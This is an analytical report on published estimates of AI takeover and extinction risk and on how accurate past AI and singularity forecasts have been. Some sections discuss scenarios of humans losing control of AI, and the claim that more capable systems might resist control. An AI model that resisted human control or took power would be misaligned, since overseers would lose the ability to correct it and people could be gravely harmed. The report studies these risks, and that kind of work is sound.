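Several published estimates appear to answer the same question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the risk of human extinction, and EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* gives a result for AI. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question it asked in 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest survey.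 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published his own estimate in September 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High", no number |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest path | None stated | About 50% |
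| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |

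No row in the table gives the probability of losing control through an intelligence explosion within a few years. Christiano comes closest, but his coin-flip estimate is conditional, and he put no number on the three-year risk. He called that risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, and saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to twelve months. He had used the same words in September, when he spoke of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

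Christiano also told his Toronto audience that, for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the remark implies at least about a 20% chance of dying in such an accident. That is the chance of death over a lifetime, not of humans losing control within a few years.

Part of the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and Carlsmith comes from the definition, because his figure includes takeovers that leave people alive and theirs does not. If takeovers had a 5% chance and one in thirteen led to extinction, both figures would be right. It is more likely that the superforecasters also doubted that a takeover would happen. The AI experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Which group deserves more trust depends partly on how well each has predicted AI progress, which a later section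 examines.

The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects disaster only in the 22nd century could answer 10% and still think the next three years safe. The wording also varies within each survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version of the 2023 question with a 100-year limit. Another version asked about "extremely bad" outcomes on the assumption that AI could already outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Because of that assumption, these answers are not comparable with estimates that include the chance that such AI never arrives.

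The newest survey appeared in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the invited researchers replied and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Of those who answered, 51% gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. The worry is common among people who publish AI research, but the survey cannot show whether they are right.

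The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience a version of the 2023 question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People often attend such events because the subject already worries them. Carlsmith says that he and most of the people with whom he discusses AI are self-selected in the same way.

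In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. These estimates aren't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, because losses of $100 billion were enough to qualify as catastrophic. That is a tenth of the damage in his fourth premise, and such losses could occur without any loss of human control.

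### Why there is no reference class

Christiano says there is no reference class for AI takeover, meaning no group of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. No society has built machines more capable than its people, so there are no outcomes to count. One could look instead at new technologies, which people have usually kept under control, or at encounters between peoples of very unequal power, which often ended badly for the weaker side. These comparisons lead to very different estimates, and choosing between them requires already having a view on whether advanced AI is more like a tool or a rival.

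Christiano adds that no quantitative model can supply the number either, so an answer of 10%, 50% or 90% would be an opinion. Geoffrey Hinton similarly says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate".

Probability estimates are still useful, even though they are not measurements. Two people who both speak of a "significant risk" may disagree by a factor of ten without noticing, and Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise mainly so that others can see where they disagree with him.

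### Implying a loss of control and giving reason for concern

An intelligence explosion does not logically imply loss of control, because someone can consistently expect the first without the second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought whose members expect automated AI R&D to give the leading developer overwhelming power, and expect that developer to keep its AI under control. Members of another school largely agree about the pace of AI but think people will lose control. The two schools disagree about facts, such as how well alignment methods will work on systems smarter than their makers.

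Engineers would close a bridge that had a 5% chance of collapsing this year, even though it would probably stand. Similarly, an argument can justify precautions against AI without showing that disaster is likely.

The claim that people will probably lose control through an explosion by the end of 2029 requires all five steps in the table to happen by then. If the steps were equally probable, each would need a chance of about 87%, given the earlier ones, for the whole chain to reach 50%. The evidence might justify that much confidence in steps 1 and 2, but not in the other three, because the feedback loop may not yet sustain itself, researchers dispute whether more capable systems would resist control, and developers could still stop their systems in 2026.

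## Singularity dates proposed before 2010 and how accurate they were

Checking a singularity date requires knowing what the forecaster expected to happen, by when, and with what probability. Early forecasts often leave out at least one of these. A forecaster who describes the event vaguely can claim success whatever happens, and one who gives no deadline can always say the event is still to come. The probability matters because a failed forecast is weaker evidence of poor judgment if the forecaster thought the event 55% likely than if they were certain.

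In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed questions. No program managed this by then. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Because Turing described the test, we can say that he was up to 25 years too early.

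In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala mention that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040. This prediction is harder to assess because readers have to study his 2007 paper closely to work out what would count as an Omega point.

### Dates from Good to Kurzweil

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No such machine existed when the century ended. If he meant a probability of 60%, he was allowing a 40% chance that this would happen, so a single miss can't show that his estimate was too high.

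In 1985, Ray Solomonoff calculated an interval instead of a date. Once AI takes over computer research, computer speed would double infinitely many times within four years. People still do much of that research, so the calculation's accuracy cannot yet be judged.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. He estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast in 2003 for about $5 million. Moravec was right about the hardware, but no machine with human intelligence followed.

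Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for three decades, he added fixed dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the fixed dates are a fairer test of his prediction, and 2030 has not yet passed. "Surprised" could mean that he gave the other years a 5% chance or a 25% chance. His prediction also included routes other than AI, such as improving the human brain.

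Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*, published in 1996 when he was a teenager, put the singularity in 2021, though he wrote that he wanted to get there sooner. He used the same series of ever shorter doublings as Solomonoff, starting from the point where computers would match his estimate of the brain's processing power. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found, guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither prediction came true, and Yudkowsky later disowned much of his writing from those years.

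Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece, which is much more demanding than a five-minute test. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the singularity itself in 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. There is no agreed way to measure this, so people may still disagree after 2045 about whether he was right.

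| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Stated confidence | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Above 50% | Failed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Endless doublings of computer speed | Four years after AI takes over the research | None | Undecidable |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | About 2038 | None | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | "Surprised" if later | Open |
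| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity through faster computers | 2021 | None | Failed |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | AI that surpasses people | 2020 | Best guess | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | A bet at equal stakes | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | None | Open, but hard to judge |

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. It was not a forecast about AI. The quantity that would become infinite on that day was the number of people on Earth. They fitted this formula to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

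N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator approaches zero. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 2 in the growth equation for AI. The paper gave the date a margin of about five and a half years either way. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, so he and his coauthors probably did not mean the exact day seriously.

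| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 |

The formula was still only about 12% too high after forty years. When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve they had fitted by arguing that people cooperate against hunger, disease and other dangers, so a larger population can protect itself better and grow faster. This described much of history fairly well. But from the 1960s onwards, parents in more and more countries chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. As a result, larger populations and better technology no longer led to faster population growth.

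The formula's error appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the total population. According to the formula, population should have been growing by 2.1% a year in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, began to slow around 1970, and fell to about 1.8% in 1980, 1.3% in 2000 and 1% in 2020. Total population still stayed above the formula's curve until the mid-1990s, so for more than thirty years a comparison of totals alone would have suggested that the formula was slightly too low.

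The formula also left out a limit that was obvious from the start. Population growth of 14% a year would require more than half of all women of childbearing age to give birth every year. A curve can fit two thousand years of data without reflecting such a limit if growth in those years never came near it.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in AI dates using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint of any range, and when a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. This method mixed somewhat different events and hid how unsure each forecaster was.

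The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But many people expected AI to arrive a similar number of years in the future. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

One suggested explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make researchers' work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts only weak evidence of such a preference, since two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the range. A forecaster may have good reasons to say "twenty years", but if people would say it in any decade, their answer cannot depend much on how AI is progressing.

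AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds some support for this in a cleaned version of the data. The researchers removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 entries to 65. In this version, the date of a prediction was almost unrelated to how many years away the person placed AI (a correlation of 0.13). However, most of the entries came from the two decades before the researchers compiled the data, so they provide little evidence about longer trends.

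The few very early forecasters were more optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six predictions from before 1980 placed AI less than 30 years ahead. The median for the whole set was 30 years, so this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But people with exciting views are more likely to make public predictions like these. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The common belief that AI researchers of that time all thought success was near is therefore based on a few well-known optimists.

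The same difference appears in later data. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear gap. Singularity dates collected from books and interviews are therefore probably too early to represent the field.

### The experts who were not experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a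 date therefore counted as a non-expert.

Moravec, Good, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, which gave the first two columns of figures below. The last column is AI Impacts' median for predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are those working specifically on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

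| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a good deal, although the medians for futurists and others come from only six people each. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they understand it better, or because those who already believed AI was near chose the field. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't show which group is right until more of the dates have passed.

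The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but doesn't show that they predict better. Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that did not depend on the spreadsheet: experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, as with short-range weather forecasts. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2030 had no such feedback.

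They also distinguish progress through "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters predicted AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed. This assumes that AI needs only grind, and the forecasters often didn't argue for that assumption. Moravec's supercomputer is an example of how this method can fail even when the hardware arrives on time.

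### The Maes–Garreau claim

Sceptics sometimes say that people predict that the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Maes's informal survey of people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy, but according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

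Armstrong and Sotala tested whether predictions of human-level AI cluster around the forecaster's expected death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in the same ten-year window, so there is little sign of a cluster.

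AI Impacts used a different test. If people chose dates near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would predict much shorter times than younger ones. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted time was −0.017, practically zero.

These results count against the strict claim about AI, but not necessarily against Maes's original observation, which was about copying a mind into a computer. Such copying might directly save someone from death, so wishful thinking could affect its predicted dates more than those for AI. Kelly's own small search for singularity dates supported only the weaker claim that many people expect the singularity within their lifetimes. People could expect this simply because they sincerely think AI is twenty or thirty years away, so this finding gives no reason to dismiss a date.

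### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made many predictions for specific years, so people can grade his method before his singularity date arrives. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. The grades people have given his predictions range from excellent to very poor.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
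|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% | Not given |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil got his own figure of 86% by counting 115 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. The volunteer grades come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), which divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers marked these on a five-point scale from true to false and were about evenly split. A separate group, recruited through a website for volunteer work, was much harsher.

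Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, asking 34 volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they marked 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. They agreed unanimously on only five predictions, which were all about convincing virtual reality and all marked false. Kurzweil did much better with a prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still have little privacy.

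The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's predictions become less accurate over longer periods, which matters for his predictions for 2029 and 2045. It could also mean that he expects the right things too soon. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that several of his software predictions, such as live captions and everyday machine translation, had come true only in the previous few years. If progress runs ten years behind Kurzweil's schedule, his date of 2029 becomes 2039. If it moves at half the speed he expected in 1999, the date becomes 2059. Delay alone doesn't explain the error in his prediction that computers would use carbon nanotubes instead of silicon by 2019, because chipmakers were not moving in that direction.

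A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's theory. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. They were not, but the COVID-19 pandemic made most of both remote for a while in 2020. Whether he deserves credit depends on whether one grades the prediction or the reasoning behind it.

### How wording and counting change the score

In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, with images written directly onto people's retinas. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, examines this prediction in IEEE Spectrum. Taken literally, it was false. If it meant only that small devices would do much of the work of desktop computers, it was unremarkable, because this was already happening in 2005, when smartphones and pocket computers were on sale.

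Words such as "common" leave similar room for interpretation. Kurzweil had predicted displays built into glasses. In 2010 he defended this prediction by saying that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. He also said that many if not most chips already used three-dimensional designs. But a 2008 market study had projected that even in 2015 such designs would make up only about a quarter of the market for memory chips and 6% of the market for other chips.

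Accuracy scores depend as much on how predictions are counted as on how they are worded. In the book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 long-distance roads would be intelligent, with systems that guide cars, but that local roads would mostly remain conventional. Armstrong's exercise counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50% on the passage, although its only surprising claim was wrong. He would have scored zero if the passage had been counted as one prediction.

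Suppose a hypothetical book has 40 passages with three claims each, and each claim independently has a 50% chance of being right. A grader could correctly score the book at about 50% by counting individual claims, or at about 12.5% by counting only passages in which all three claims are right.

Predictions also depend on one another. If three claims follow from a fourth and the fourth is wrong, one grader may record a single miss and another may record four. Splitting the prediction hurts the author here, though it helped in the roads example. An accuracy percentage therefore means little without the list of predictions and the rule for dividing them. The graders' knowledge also matters, since a volunteer who has never heard of a new device may mark a correct prediction about it false.

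The software engineer Dan Luu gave the lowest grade in the table. He strictly graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Four of the 59 he could grade were right. Including a few he had left out as doubtful raised the result to 7 of 62, or 11%. Luu adds that the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse.

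Luu attributes the failures to Kurzweil's confidence that progress in almost every field is exponential or faster. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. It actually rose by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, fifteen years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029. To his credit, he has kept his date for the Turing test at 2029.

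### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Luu's post is partly a reply to Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky wanted to answer people who dismiss all forecasts about advanced AI on the grounds that nobody can predict the distant future. He asked Arb Research to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their novels, so he had not picked them because their predictions had been accurate.

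Arb counted about 44% of Asimov's predictions as correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's, including only predictions made at least thirty years ahead. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, especially because Heinlein got only 1 right of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle.

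Karnofsky concludes that casual guesses by novelists did about as well as one might expect from a thoughtful person. Recent AI forecasters have worked much harder, collected surveys and stated probabilities. He argues that even if they do no better than Asimov, a roughly 50% chance that they are right is enough to take them seriously.

Luu first objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out Arb's category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Luu would exclude ambiguous predictions but count near misses as misses. If every prediction in the category were counted as a miss, Asimov's score would fall to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. The proper figures lie somewhere between these and Karnofsky's, so this correction alone does not change the results much.

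Luu's complaint about vague predictions is more serious. Arb marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it consisted mainly of questions about how computers might affect sport. In another, the author said only that something "may well" happen. Luu would not have graded either, because nothing could have proved them wrong.

Luu also criticizes Karnofsky's use of the volunteer grades for Kurzweil, which Karnofsky called somewhere between mediocre and fine. The published percentages pool all the volunteers' marks, although many volunteers skipped predictions. Luu instead averaged the marks for each of the 105 predictions for 2019, and only 3 of the averages rounded to "true". This is a fair criticism of the 12% figure, but averaging also reduces the share of clearly false predictions, from 52% to about 30% (32 of 105). Averaging pushes disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale,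 so fewer count as either true or clearly false.

Luu compared the futurists on a Wikipedia list with people he remembered as good predictors. Among the futurists with enough clear predictions to grade, the best was right about 10% of the time, while the programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time. Luu thinks the futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood, whereas Yegge knew his field well and examined his own mistakes. He admits that he chose the good predictors from memory, which may have biased the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years.

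According to Luu, the newer AI forecasts that Karnofsky trusts share the futurists' weakness. He describes a report that puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 between 34% and 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. He thinks the estimates of that price drop are guesses made without deep knowledge of chips. Stating the result as a probability does not make such guesses more reliable.

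Karnofsky's modest claim mostly holds up. A record of 30% or 40% on difficult questions is useful, and Luu's own examples suggest that informed people can forecast some way ahead. But the hit rates do not show that a particular forecast about AI has an even chance of being right. Asimov's successes include phones with screens and unmanned missions to Mars, which have little in common with a machine more intelligent than humans.

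A low hit rate also matters less than overconfidence. Karnofsky discusses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Graders later judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90% to 95% confidence, which would make them badly overconfident. Had they claimed 45%, the same predictions would have been well calibrated. A high hit rate can also have limited value. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets when Luu wrote, but he mostly bets against other people's wild claims. His record shows good judgement about what will not happen soon, but such bets would rarely give early warning of a great change.

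### Old failures and new dates

Until superhuman AI arrives, every singularity date that has passed must have failed, so the past failures don't show that the next date will fail too. Suppose that in 1990 a hundred people had each chosen a different year from 1991 to 2090. By the end of 2026, 36 of them would have been wrong, whether superhuman AI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2080, so we can't use the number of failures to judge which year is more likely.

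The forecasters' errors are more informative. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 and Moravec's forecast of a supercomputer as powerful as the brain show that fast enough hardware does not by itself produce human-level AI. Von Foerster's population curve shows that a feedback loop can last for centuries and then stop within a generation. Statements in the database suggest that people who publicly announce dates expect AI sooner than those who answer surveys. These are reasons to ask what a new date is based on and who is offering it, and to discount dates that depend on extrapolating a single curve.

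Today's forecasters can also use evidence that Good and Vinge did not have. In 1965 and 1993, AI was hardly speeding up AI research, so nobody could measure the effect. METR could investigate it at Anthropic in 2026. Current forecasters may still misread such evidence, but the failure of Good's date is little evidence that they have, because he gave it before the relevant machines existed.

Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain of any AI date. More uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, though many readers take it as a reason to expect AI later. If a forecaster's probabilities follow a bell curve centred on the start of 2040, with a standard deviation of five years, the chance of AI arriving before 2030 is about 2%. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation to ten years because of the record of past predictions, that chance rises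 to about 16%, and the chance of AI arriving after 2050 rises by the same amount.

A correct date also would not by itself confirm the predicted consequences. Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared. If such intelligence appears by 2030, his date will have been right, but people could still be in control of it.

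## Forecasts since 2016 and how they have fared

Good and Vinge each gave a date and briefly said how sure they were. Forecasters since 2016 have more often defined the event in advance and spread their probability over many years. Many also forecast smaller milestones, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, so readers can check part of a forecast long before its main date.

Spreading probability across dates also shows how unsure a forecaster is. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, gave a median of January 2030 for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

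### The Brier score

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- 80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 80% for an event that does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect to score 0.16 by saying 80%, but 0.20 by saying 100%. Good forecasters are sometimes unlucky, so a score on one question is weak evidence of skill. The method works best with dozens of questions, but the arrival of the first superintelligence would provide only one.

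### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times on when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio reports the year by which the combined answers gave it a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
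| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date barely changed in the first six years, then moved twelve years earlier in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, which probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023, but it surveyed authors from two conferences the first time and from six publication venues the second, so some of the shift could reflect different respondents.

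The wording of a question affects the answers more than eight years of progress did. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the latest median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. Both medians have moved earlier. The median for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence for any particular year than for the shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates.

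The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve choices. These choices may be why some publications give 2060 for the 2022 survey instead of 2059.

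Nobody can check these dates yet, but the surveys also asked about nearer milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports at least a 50% chance of AI reaching each of two milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. According to VentureBeat, the respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that a top journal would publish, and 27 years to solve a famous open question such as a Millennium Prize problem.

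In November 2026, three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, with Claude's help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the first version had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If mathematicians accept the proof, and if an AI working with a person counts, the survey's median was about 24 years too late.

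*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts asked in 2025 gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. If the Riemann proof counts, the 81% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast has a score of 0.49.

### Tournaments, panels and Metaculus

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer test, because its questions had fixed deadlines that have now passed. Between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war to make predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate,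 and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

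The experts therefore deserve somewhat more trust than the superforecasters on AI progress, but this only slightly supports the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk. There were few AI questions, and all of them depended on how fast language models would improve, so one wrong assumption could have made every answer inaccurate. Someone can also predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether AI would kill everyone.

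The institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, who answer new questions every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts who disagreed about the Millennium problems belonged to this panel.

The panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

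Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions with concrete definitions. "Weakly general AI" means a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn an old Atari game from limited play. The "first general AI system" must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from a kit, which requires a capable robot.

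At the start of 2022, the first median was in the early 2040s and the second was in the 2050s. By the spring of 2023, after GPT-4's release, they had fallen to about 2025–26 and 2032.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was for several years the best-known model of AI timelines. It forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, would arrive. Cotra used biology to estimate a range for the computation needed to train such a system. The range ran from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

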